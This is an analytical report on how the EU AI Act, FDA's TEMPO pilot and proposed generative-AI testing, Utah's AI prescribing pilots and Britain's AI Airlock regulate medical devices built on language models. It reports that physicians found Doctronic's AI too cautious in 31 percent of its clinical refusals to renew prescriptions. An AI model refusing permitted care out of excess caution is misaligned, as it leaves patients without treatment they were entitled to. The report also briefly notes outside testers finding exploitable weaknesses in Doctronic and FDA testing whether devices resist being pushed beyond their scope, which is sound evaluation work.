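The chatbot's developer stops being the provider of the hospital's version, but it has to help the hospital comply. Under the omnibus, the developer must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the hospital targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis already comes close.

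The chest-pain company is more affected by another part of Article 25, which requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 text explicitly lists AI models among these components and makes both sides liable to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a developer would sign agreements with everyone who builds a medical product on a model anyone can download.

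American device makers have to bargain for such terms, but the EU rule gives the company a legal claim to an agreement. It doesn't set a notice period for the developer to replace the model, so the company would have to argue that it can't comply without notice. The rule will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

### Whether Article 53 documents satisfy a notified body

Until then, the company has to rely on whatever contract it can get and on the documents that Article 53 requires. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of those documents. The table compares these contents with what a notified body will need to know about the chest-pain assistant.

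| What the notified body needs to know | What Annex XII guarantees | Where the rest can come from |
|---|---|---|
| How the software works | Architecture, number of parameters, formats of inputs and outputs | The company's own design documents |
| Whether the data represent the patients | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated them | The company's tests on its own patient cases |
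| How often the answers are right | Nothing | The company's tests |
| How the model tends to fail | Nothing specific | The company's tests and the developer |
| When the model will change | The release date | A contract |
| How the model is protected against tampering | Nothing | A contract |

Most surprisingly, Annex XII doesn't require developers to share their own evaluation results with companies that build on the model, though developers must record those results for the authorities. Article 53 does require the documents to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which is hard to achieve without any test results. But a developer could argue that a general description is enough, or that the details are trade secrets.

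A notified body can't request the evaluation file either, because developers are required to give it only to the AI Office and national authorities. It would help if developers could show the file directly to the notified body in confidence, much as FDA has suggested that developers submit information about their models to the agency.

The company could fill many of the gaps without the developer's help. It can measure how often the assistant misses a heart attack by running it on real cases. That evidence is also more useful than the developer's general scores on medical exams, because it concerns the product's intended patients and task.

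The Act requires an independent evaluation, but a device maker can't tell from a statement that the training data came from "public web pages" whether the data included the test cases. The company would do better to test the model on unpublished hospital records. Annex XII also does not require the model developer to announce new versions.

The Act is also unclear about how far its data rules reach. Article 10 requires high-risk systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data" to have training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria. On a strict reading, the model developer's whole training set would have to be representative of people with chest pain. The company couldn't show that, and the requirement would make little sense for text gathered from the web. But for systems that don't use such techniques, the criteria apply only to the test data. A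 company that only writes instructions for an existing model could argue that its product belongs in that group, and a notified body could reply that the product plainly contains a trained model. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 10, and until it does the company can't know which reading its notified body will adopt.

Prof. Valmed got its certificate before Article 53 applied, so a notified body can evidently certify a product built on a language model without the documents that article requires, though that assessment was under the MDR alone. The Article 53 documents should be enough to describe the model in the technical file, but the company will also need its own tests and a good contract to show that the assistant is safe.

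### How medical devices stayed under the Act

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The proposal left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply alongside the Act's high-risk rules. Section B lists other product laws, including those on aviation. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products under those laws, and the EU writes AI requirements into the laws themselves instead.

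The Commission's separate proposal of 16 December to change Rule 11 also included moving the device regulations to Section B. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the Commission would then have to write high-risk requirements for device law, taking the Act's own requirements into account. Device makers would have to satisfy only the device regulations.

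The European Parliament took up the idea in its March 2026 position on the omnibus. It wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, wanted medical devices to stay under both regimes. Negotiations failed on 28 April, according to the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe (2026). On 7 May, Parliament and the Council agreed to move only machinery.

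The adopted text confirms that outcome, moving only the product law on machinery. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. For medical devices, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, so the dates in MDCG's 2025 paper are outdated.

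Three other changes affect the chest-pain company. The first could reduce duplicate duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because product laws already give equal or better protection. Parliament or the Council can block its decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that makers must satisfy both the Act and the product laws in full unless such limits take effect.

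The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A chatbot that only explains the menus of an MRI scanner won't be high-risk unless its failure could endanger someone. The change doesn't affect the chest-pain assistant, which is itself a medical device.

The 2026 omnibus also clarifies that if a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. MDCG had assumed that each copy counted separately, so copies sold after the deadline would have to comply. Prof. Valmed could benefit from this rule, and so could the chest-pain company if it launched in 2027.

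The rule could give the company another reason to stay with an older model, because switching to a better one might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once.

The Commission's December proposal is a separate bill, and the omnibus did not decide its outcome. In June 2026 MedTech Europe said that the revision of the device regulations was still under way and that it would use the revision to press for the same change. Devices could therefore still move to Section B before the high-risk duties apply to them.

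### The dispute over double assessment

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device regulations are already rigorous, so the Act adds complexity without raising the standard and could delay patients' access to new technology. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) makes a similar case for technology companies, saying that 95 percent of Europe's medical technology companies are small or growing firms and that companies no longer launch devices in the EU first.

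DIGITALEUROPE also claims that machinery makers' exemption from the Act's parallel regime saves a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It bases this on a 2025 study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, and gives no figure for device makers. The omnibus also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

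For medical devices, one notified body does both checks in a single procedure, so the term "double assessment" is misleading. The company must still meet two sets of requirements and work out where they overlap. The industry's argument is strongest here, because a company with 15 employees can spend months on cross-references without making anyone safer.

The argument is weaker when it combines two claims, that the Act adds a large cost and that it requires little new work. If device law already covers nearly everything, a careful company should have done most of the work. Gilbert thinks this is roughly true, and that a responsible company with a good quality system was probably already doing most of what the Act requires. If compliance really costs hundreds of thousands of euros more, some of that money probably pays for work that device law never required.

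The case for keeping devices under the Act is that device law doesn't explicitly address some risks of AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Gilbert considers the Act's requirement for human oversight particularly important and wants more explicit rules on transparency. He welcomed the plan to put AI requirements into device law, but worried that their status would be uncertain while the Commission rewrote them. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing organizations, raises a similar concern about the machinery exemption, though groups that certify products have an interest in keeping the rules. It thinks the exemption could fragment the rules and create more bureaucracy, Taylor Wessing reports.

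The trade associations don't mention that the move would also affect a company's relationship with its model supplier. Article 25, which obliges the developer to agree to supply information and access, would no longer apply directly to devices once they were in Section B. When the omnibus moved machinery, it required the Commission to carry over the Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reports, but the list doesn't include Article 25. If devices moved on the same terms, the chest-pain company would lose its claim to an agreement with the developer.

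Article 53 would still apply, because it regulates models, not devices, but the company might get less from it. The documents it requires have to help the company comply with its obligations under the AI Act, most of which would now be in device law. A developer could then argue that it owed the company very little. Legislators could prevent this by writing the developer's duties into the device regulations and extending Article 53 to cover obligations under them.

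## TEMPO and Utah: supervised use before authorization

The EU requires a company to have its evidence ready before a hospital can buy its product, and normally the United States does too. Since January 2026, two American programmes have let patients use products while the makers are still gathering evidence, and clinicians are supposed to catch the products' mistakes. FDA runs one, a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The state of Utah runs the other, in which AI renews prescriptions and has recently begun to issue new ones.

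### What FDA waives, and for whom

FDA set out the pilot in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a notice published that December. A maker can ask FDA not to enforce the premarket authorization requirement. It can also ask for relief from the rules on testing unauthorized devices in people, including those on informed consent and ethics review. FDA decides case by case how much to grant. Under TEMPO, enforcement discretion goes to a named company for a named device, whereas FDA's enforcement discretion for wellness products covers anyone whose product fits a description.

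The permission applies only inside ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026. ACCESS pays care organizations a recurring amount for managing a patient's chronic condition and ties the payment to measurable results, such as lower blood pressure. A maker that offered the same device for the same purpose outside ACCESS would still need authorization. The pilot covers four clinical areas:

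- early heart, kidney and metabolic risk, meaning high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes, or excess weight around the waist
- established diabetes, chronic kidney disease or atherosclerotic heart disease
- chronic muscle or joint pain
- depression or anxiety

FDA expects to select up to about ten makers in each area, or 40 in all. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that ACCESS will expand that year to cover conditions such as chronic lung disease and substance use disorder. FDA's rules for TEMPO, however, name only the original four areas.

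According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company must be based in the United States and have a finished device that is used under a clinician's supervision and poses no potential for serious risk to patients. It must also provide safety data and some reason to expect a benefit. But FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot.

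Care organizations must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* describes this as telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to FDA. A patient who is told both things could still assume that FDA had checked whether the device works.

In return, the maker collects data during ordinary care, shares them with FDA and is expected to apply for authorization. The notice suggests a plan with performance goals, a statistical analysis and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on injuries, new risks and progress. FDA warns that selection doesn't predict whether it will authorize the device.

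The notice doesn't mention a comparison group, which could be a serious weakness. People tend to join a blood pressure programme when their readings are high, and some of those readings would have fallen anyway. Without data on similar patients who didn't use the device, FDA would struggle to tell how much of the improvement came from the software. In August the agency asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and TEMPO already does this on a small scale.

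### The first four participants

FDA named Dexcom as the first TEMPO participant on 22 July 2026, and named Cadence on 5 August. Limbic and SonderMind had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

| Company and product | What it does | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI-generated insights to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and to guide behaviour | FDA lists no exclusions |
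| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Proposes starting or adjusting blood pressure drugs, for a clinician to approve | People with heart failure, active cancer or dialysis, and pregnant women |
| Limbic, Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through an AI voice on the telephone | Includes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80 |
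| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults with moderate depression or anxiety through a phone app, alongside therapy or drugs | People with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |

All four must report real-world data on these intended uses. Cadence plans to report on safety, performance and patient outcomes, according to MedTech Dive, and Limbic will also collect data on how patients use its service.

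Becker's Behavioral Health reports that both Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, but that term is not very informative about Cadence. FDA's description of Cadence's HypertensionOS refers to a fixed protocol and "deterministic safety checks". The consultancy Innolitics concludes in *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) that the published treatment logic is rule-based. Any generative AI probably works outside the dosing logic, as in UpDoc's app.

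Among 23,638 patients in Cadence's care programme, the share who reached their blood pressure goal rose from 21.5 to 36.6 percent. However, the study had no control group, and only 57 percent of patients were still taking measurements after a year. The software encodes a protocol that Cadence's clinicians had been running by hand, so these results are mainly evidence for the protocol rather than the software.

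Human review deserves more attention here than in most products because Cadence makes the software, runs the care organization and employs the clinicians who approve the software's proposals. Innolitics points out that this arrangement makes it easier to collect data and trace errors, but also means that the reviewers work for the company whose product they review. The share of proposals they reject would be worth publishing. A rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that the clinicians aren't checking its proposals carefully.

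In Limbic's product, a language model does much more of the clinical work. Patients talk to the voice agent in scheduled 20-minute calls. Clinicians employed by Limbic review sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, and a clinician stays responsible for each patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026) describes a study that Limbic published in *Nature Medicine* in March. The researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one therapy-style session with a human therapist, a general-purpose model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. That software screens what the patient says, writes the model's instructions, and checks each reply before the patient hears it. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing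 who or what had led each session. Sessions with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, compared with 3.2 for the model alone, and scored higher than sessions with human therapists.

The study tested four underlying models, and their scores moved closer together once Limbic's software surrounded them. If performance depends mostly on the surrounding software, a maker has a better case for listing a model swap in a change control plan, which would help when an outside developer replaces the underlying model.

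A good transcript doesn't prove that a patient recovers, though, and each volunteer had only one session. None reported a risk of self-harm, so the study couldn't test the situation in which a mistake would matter most. Limbic excludes suicidal patients from Unpacked, but someone may become suicidal during treatment, and the software then has to detect this. Its detector for risky messages scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. If the two kinds of error were balanced, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. It may well be tuned to miss fewer and raise more false alarms, but the F1 score alone isn't enough to tell.

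### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules, usually for one to three years, for a company that wants to try an AI product. Its first agreement on prescriptions, with the startup Doctronic, began in January 2026 and runs for 12 months. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, according to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

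A patient asks Doctronic's AI to renew a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI checks the patient's history and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs but can't change a dose, start a new drug or handle controlled substances.

In October the state let a second company, Nolla Health, go further. Its AI issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A renewal relies on an earlier clinician's diagnosis, but for a new prescription someone has to decide that the patient has acne. Oversight loosens in stages in both pilots:

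| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Second | The company checks 10 percent of cases | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| Third | The company checks random samples | A physician checks a weekly sample |

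Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after launch, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the rest, and a second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician approved the renewal. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time.

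Doctronic said at launch that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The 91 percent figure is the better guide to the AI's performance in the pilot, because the 97 percent figure counts a renewal as right if either physician approved it. In about a third of the disputed cases, neither did. Doctronic's own physicians made all of these judgements, though the state has started an independent review.

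The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by about the third month of the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, since a physician had to approve each prescription. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately trying to trick the system might exploit, but the Office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The Office doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps patients.

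In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. Critics have focused on Doctronic's access to medical records. It can see which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not necessarily laboratory results or a specialist's notes. For example, if a patient takes chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium, the pharmacy record would show that the patient collected the tablets last month, but not that a blood test last week found dangerously low potassium.

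The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that many ordinary renewals rely on no better information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because pharmacists meet the patient and a full record helps most in chronic illness. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but still serve those who refuse.

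It reasons partly that Doctronic's list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet in the same memo it proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results for several drugs that would stay, including chlorthalidone and two blood thinners. Members of the licensing board had raised some of these concerns, so their objections seem to have made the pilot safer even though the state refused to stop it.

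### Practising medicine or selling a device

Software that prescribes falls under both the states' power over medical practice, because issuing a prescription is a medical act, and FDA's power over devices, because the software is a product.

Utah's promise covers only state law. A state can't waive the federal requirement for device authorization, so the pilot doesn't settle whether Doctronic or Nolla needs to apply to FDA.

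In its memo, the Office treats Doctronic as "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". This weakens the argument Doctronic could make that renewing an existing prescription is closer to paperwork than to treatment, even though the Office's public page describes such renewals as administrative work. The state wants Doctronic to be responsible as a doctor would be, and a product that does what a doctor does for a patient looks very much like one intended for treatment.

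Doctronic's second argument would be the exemption for clinical decision support. While a physician reviews every renewal, the company can argue that its AI only advises a professional. FDA might reply that "renew this drug" is a specific treatment instruction, although since January it has been lenient where only one option is clinically appropriate. In the second stage, no physician sees 90 percent of the cases, so the software no longer supports a professional in those decisions. Nolla has the same problem from its 101st patient on. The state may therefore be loosening its oversight just as the companies lose their best argument for staying outside FDA regulation.

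FDA has treated similar software as a device. TEMPO admits only products that meet the legal definition of a device, and FDA selected HypertensionOS, which proposes drug changes even though a clinician approves each one. FDA also cleared UpDoc's insulin app as a device when the doctor had written the dosing rules. Software that renews a blood pressure drug with less supervision probably meets the definition too. FDA can still choose not to enforce the rules, and it may prefer to wait when the software is only in a one-state pilot.

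Device authorization alone wouldn't allow AI to prescribe either. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a legally authorized practitioner, and states decide who qualifies. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 would let AI qualify if both the state and FDA had authorized it. That seems the most sensible way to divide the work, since FDA has the expertise to test the software and states already discipline prescribers. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the telemedicine trade group ATA Action has asked FDA for joint federal and state test programmes. A joint programme would at least keep a company from breaking one government's rules while it has the other's permission.

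### Britain's AI Airlock and the limits of each permission

Britain's medicines and devices regulator opened its AI Airlock in 2024. A company and the regulator work out how to test a difficult product before the company seeks approval, and taking part gives the company no right to sell the product. The first group included two products built on language models. Philips proposed to have a model draft the summary at the end of a radiology report, and Automedica's SmartGuideline answered clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The regulator wanted to know whether limiting a model to approved guidelines prevents wrong answers in SmartGuideline. The neurology test of Prof. Valmed suggests that a vetted library helps but isn't enough.

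| | TEMPO | Utah | AI Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Medicare patients who agree to use the device, and the clinicians responsible for them | Patients who ask for a prescription, and the company to the extent that its terms let them sue | Mainly the company, which spends time and money without gaining a right to sell |
| What the programme measures | Patient outcomes and injuries, against goals the maker proposes | Agreement with physicians and safety first, then adherence, access and cost | Whether a proposed test or safeguard works |
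| What would end the permission | Safety concerns or missed milestones, or removal of the care organization from ACCESS | Expiry of the agreement, or action by the state | There is no permission to sell that could end |

Utah found a gap in Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a stroke after an incorrect prescription renewal might have recovered less than the cost of the ambulance. The Office has proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. It would have been better to settle this before the first patient used the service.

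The rules for ending supervised use are vaguer than the rules for starting it. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that FDA has not defined in advance how long its discretion will last or what evidence it would need to continue that discretion. Utah's Office may require changes if the risks it observes warrant them, but this standard does not specify how many errors would be too many.

Nolla's published stages depend on the number of patients, and small numbers leave the rate of serious reactions uncertain. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if none of the first 500 did, it could still be about 0.6 percent. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but with a blood thinner it could mean serious harm to six patients in every thousand. A reviewer who checks one case in ten would see most of those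 mistakes only after the patient had been harmed, if at all.

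## FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative AI devices the way doctors are tested

Neither TEMPO nor the Utah pilots settle how a device that can discuss many conditions should be tested before patients rely on it. Examiners test new doctors on a sample of skills rather than on every illness, and senior doctors supervise their first years of practice. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, FDA said it was considering a similar approach for devices built on generative AI, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported.

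FDA has not committed to any of this. In the paper, it asks the public 26 questions, sets no requirements, and does not address whether it already has the legal authority to do what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing fit within existing processes, while those about monitoring after sale may need new authority. FDA could therefore probably accept a competency test in a company's next application, but Congress might have to act before the agency could require more extensive monitoring.

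### The advisory meetings behind the paper

Covington traces FDA's 2026 paper to two meetings of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) lists premarket evaluation, risk management and postmarket monitoring as the topics, and the 2026 paper is structured similarly. On the second day, Troy Tazbaz, who then ran FDA's digital health centre, asked the committee to move from problems to solutions, RAPS reported. Patients at the meeting wanted to know when their clinicians use AI, and the American Medical Association wanted makers to keep validating their products, according to MedTech Dive. The second meeting, in November 2025, covered generative AI devices for mental health.

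### A grid for risk

FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a two-axis grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps: it gives information without steering the user, it directs the user towards an action, it acts under a clinician's supervision, or it acts alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA would expect more evidence as a function moves up either axis.

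In FDA's examples, reproduced by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software does not act on the advice itself. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

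The products in earlier sections might fall on the grid as follows. FDA hasn't placed them itself, and the first two may not be devices.

| Function | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence lists antibiotics for a pneumonia patient | Non-directive, but directive if it names one drug | Possibly severe, though a doctor can check |
| ChatGPT Health advises a patient how soon to seek care | Directs an action | Severe if it misses an emergency |
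| UpDoc gives a new insulin dose | Directs an action, within the doctor's rules | Serious, though a default cap limits each change |
| HypertensionOS proposes a blood pressure drug | Acts under supervision | Serious for some patients |
| Doctronic renews a prescription that no physician reviews first | Acts alone | Mild to severe, depending on the drug |

A maker can't move a function down the grid with a disclaimer. FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive, and Crowell notes that the agency may treat an output as directing action regardless of its label. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is also considering whether a function carries more risk when its users are patients, who can't easily check the answer, or generalists doing a specialist's work. FDA would judge a chatbot on realistic conversations, because a chat can become more directive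 as it goes on. It would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

The grid resembles the EU's illustrative table for Rule 11, which also has one axis for the seriousness of the patient's situation and another for how directly the software's information leads to action. The EU table assigns the software a risk class, but FDA hasn't said how its grid relates to Classes I, II and III or how much evidence each region would require. Covington lists both among the open questions. The grid also doesn't determine whether a product is a device, which is the main question for ChatGPT Health.

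The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business federation, likes the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place the same product differently. It also worries that sudden jumps in requirements between neighbouring cells would tempt companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. That worry is reasonable, because a chatbot that says "people with these symptoms often go to hospital" could fall in a lower cell than one that says "go to hospital", even though the second message is better for someone having a heart attack.

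Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. The comparison isn't exact, because a tool's independence is only one influence on the probability of harm. If an advisory tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and doctors catch half the errors, it leads to five times as many wrong actions as an autonomous tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time, yet it sits lower on the grid. This does no harm if FDA uses the grid only to decide how much evidence to ask for, but it would be a mistake to read the grid as a ranking of how dangerous finished products are.

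### Ten things to test

The first stage of the exam is benchmarking, in which the maker tests the device on many cases without involving patients. FDA suggests ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit the device's intended use and risk. The tenth is for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own.

| Group | Element | What a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | Sends the patient for urgent care in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
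| Safety | Staying within scope | Resists attempts to push it beyond its intended use, but doesn't refuse legitimate questions |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Admits when the evidence is contested or out of date, and defers to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Follows current guidelines and spots drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
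| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Adjusts doses for weight or kidney function, converts units, questions implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suits the reader's health literacy and avoids coercive language |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Gives consistent answers across repeated runs, rephrasings and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Works equally well across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
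| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting | Notices when a tool fails and stops for a human before an irreversible step |

The test applies to "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model by itself. Limbic's therapy study shows why FDA would insist on this, since the same models scored much higher inside the company's software than alone. But a model that does well on medical exams may do worse inside an app with badly written instructions or an outdated library. A model developer's published exam results are therefore weak evidence about any device built on the model.

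FDA wants makers to set their methods and passing scores in advance, and wants the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. It is also considering whether outside organizations could run parts of the test or maintain the test sets. A common exam would let reviewers compare products, which is hard when each maker writes its own, but the questions and answers can leak. FDA says public benchmarks can suffer from contamination, where the answers may already be in the model's training data, and saturation, where every product scores near the top.

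A judge could be a language model, as long as it meets the same standard of independence. Innolitics has pressed for this since 2024 because human reviewers are expensive. It suggests that experts mark 1,000 reports and use them to train a model that marks another 9,000, instead of marking all 10,000 by hand. This saves money, but the judge and the device may have learned from much the same text. If both learned the same outdated advice, the judge will mark the device's mistake as correct, and only a human check that happens to include that case will reveal it.

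### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarking can't show how a device will perform with real people in a working clinic. FDA's second stage therefore offers five approaches, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The device answers messages or records from past patients, and reviewers judge the results. Makers may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
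2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs in a live clinic and records its outputs, but they don't affect anyone's care.
3. **Standardized patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the device, as they do in medical school exams.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians assess the device's answers on real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients or clinicians use the device and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomized trial.

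FDA says it might not always require a prospective study. The choice matters because some errors appear only when people respond to the device. For example, a shadow run of a chest-pain chatbot could show that it advised 40 patients to see a doctor soon, but not how many of them would have gone to bed instead, or would have described their pain differently if the chatbot had asked one more question.

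For questions with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is the more forgiving standard, and arguably the fairer one, since doctors make mistakes too. DHInsights points out that human clinicians don't lose their licences after a fixed number of errors. The comparison still needs to specify the type of clinician, because a chatbot that matches the median general practitioner on joint pain may fall well short of the median rheumatologist. Which of the two a patient would otherwise see varies by town.

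### How many cases a full test would need

FDA concedes that these designs may be too small to support the usual statistical claims about effectiveness, and asks the public how to set sample sizes.

A device that gives a dangerous answer in 1 percent of cases will get *n* independent test cases right in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. A perfect score is convincing only if a device this bad would rarely achieve it, say less than 5 percent of the time. The smallest *n* that makes 0.99ⁿ less than 0.05 is 299, so 299 cases without an error rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate above 1 percent. To rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent, the maker needs 2,995 such cases.

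These numbers are manageable for one indication. A chatbot that covers 100 indications, each tested separately at the 1 percent level, needs 29,900 cases. If three doctors each spend five minutes marking every answer, the marking alone takes about 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

Even that understates the task, because with 100 separate tests, a device could pass some by luck despite having too high an error rate. To be 95 percent confident about all 100 indications at once, the maker would need about 750 cases for each, or 75,000 in total. Requiring a perfect score is also harsh. A device with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. Allowing one mistake raises the number of cases needed per indication from 299 to 473.

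It is also hard to make test questions independent. Suppose the maker writes 30 patient stories and asks ten questions about each. Answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only error rates above roughly 5 percent. Testing single replies would also badly understate the risk to a patient who has a long conversation with the device. If each reply has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous error, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one.

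### What a competency test assumes

A competency test needs fewer cases because it pools them across diseases. The maker might draw 299 cases from many diseases that all require a dose adjusted for kidney function, instead of 299 for pneumonia and another 299 for gout. Testing ten elements this way takes 2,990 cases, a tenth of the earlier figure.

The saving depends on the assumption that adjusting a dose is a single skill, which the device either has or lacks. If so, success with twenty drugs predicts success with the twenty-first. If the device has instead learned each drug more or less separately, the pooled score is an average that can hide complete failure on one drug. Suppose one drug accounts for 1 in 200 of the cases the device will handle, and the device always gets that drug wrong and the others right. Its overall error rate is 0.5 percent, well below the limit, and a random sample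 of 299 cases has a 22 percent chance of not including the drug.

The assumption is shaky even for people. Medical educators have known since the 1970s that a doctor's performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on the next, which is one reason exams use many short cases. Examiners can accept this because doctors also spend years in supervised practice, where colleagues notice the gaps. Similar training also makes doctors fairly alike, so examiners have some idea of which gaps to expect.

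Language models fail in less familiar patterns. In the triage study described earlier, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it usually under-triaged worsening asthma attacks. Both kinds of case test the first element in FDA's table, recognizing danger, so an examiner who used only textbook cases would have passed the device on that element despite its failures with asthma.

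Devices can also perform worse in practice than in testing because the test cases differ from the patients. Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, notes that AI devices often do well in testing but are less reliable on real patients whose data differ from the data used to develop the model. A device may handle a typed, well-organized description of chest pain but miss the same symptoms in a rambling voice message. FDA's generalizability elements address this only for the differences that test designers think to include.

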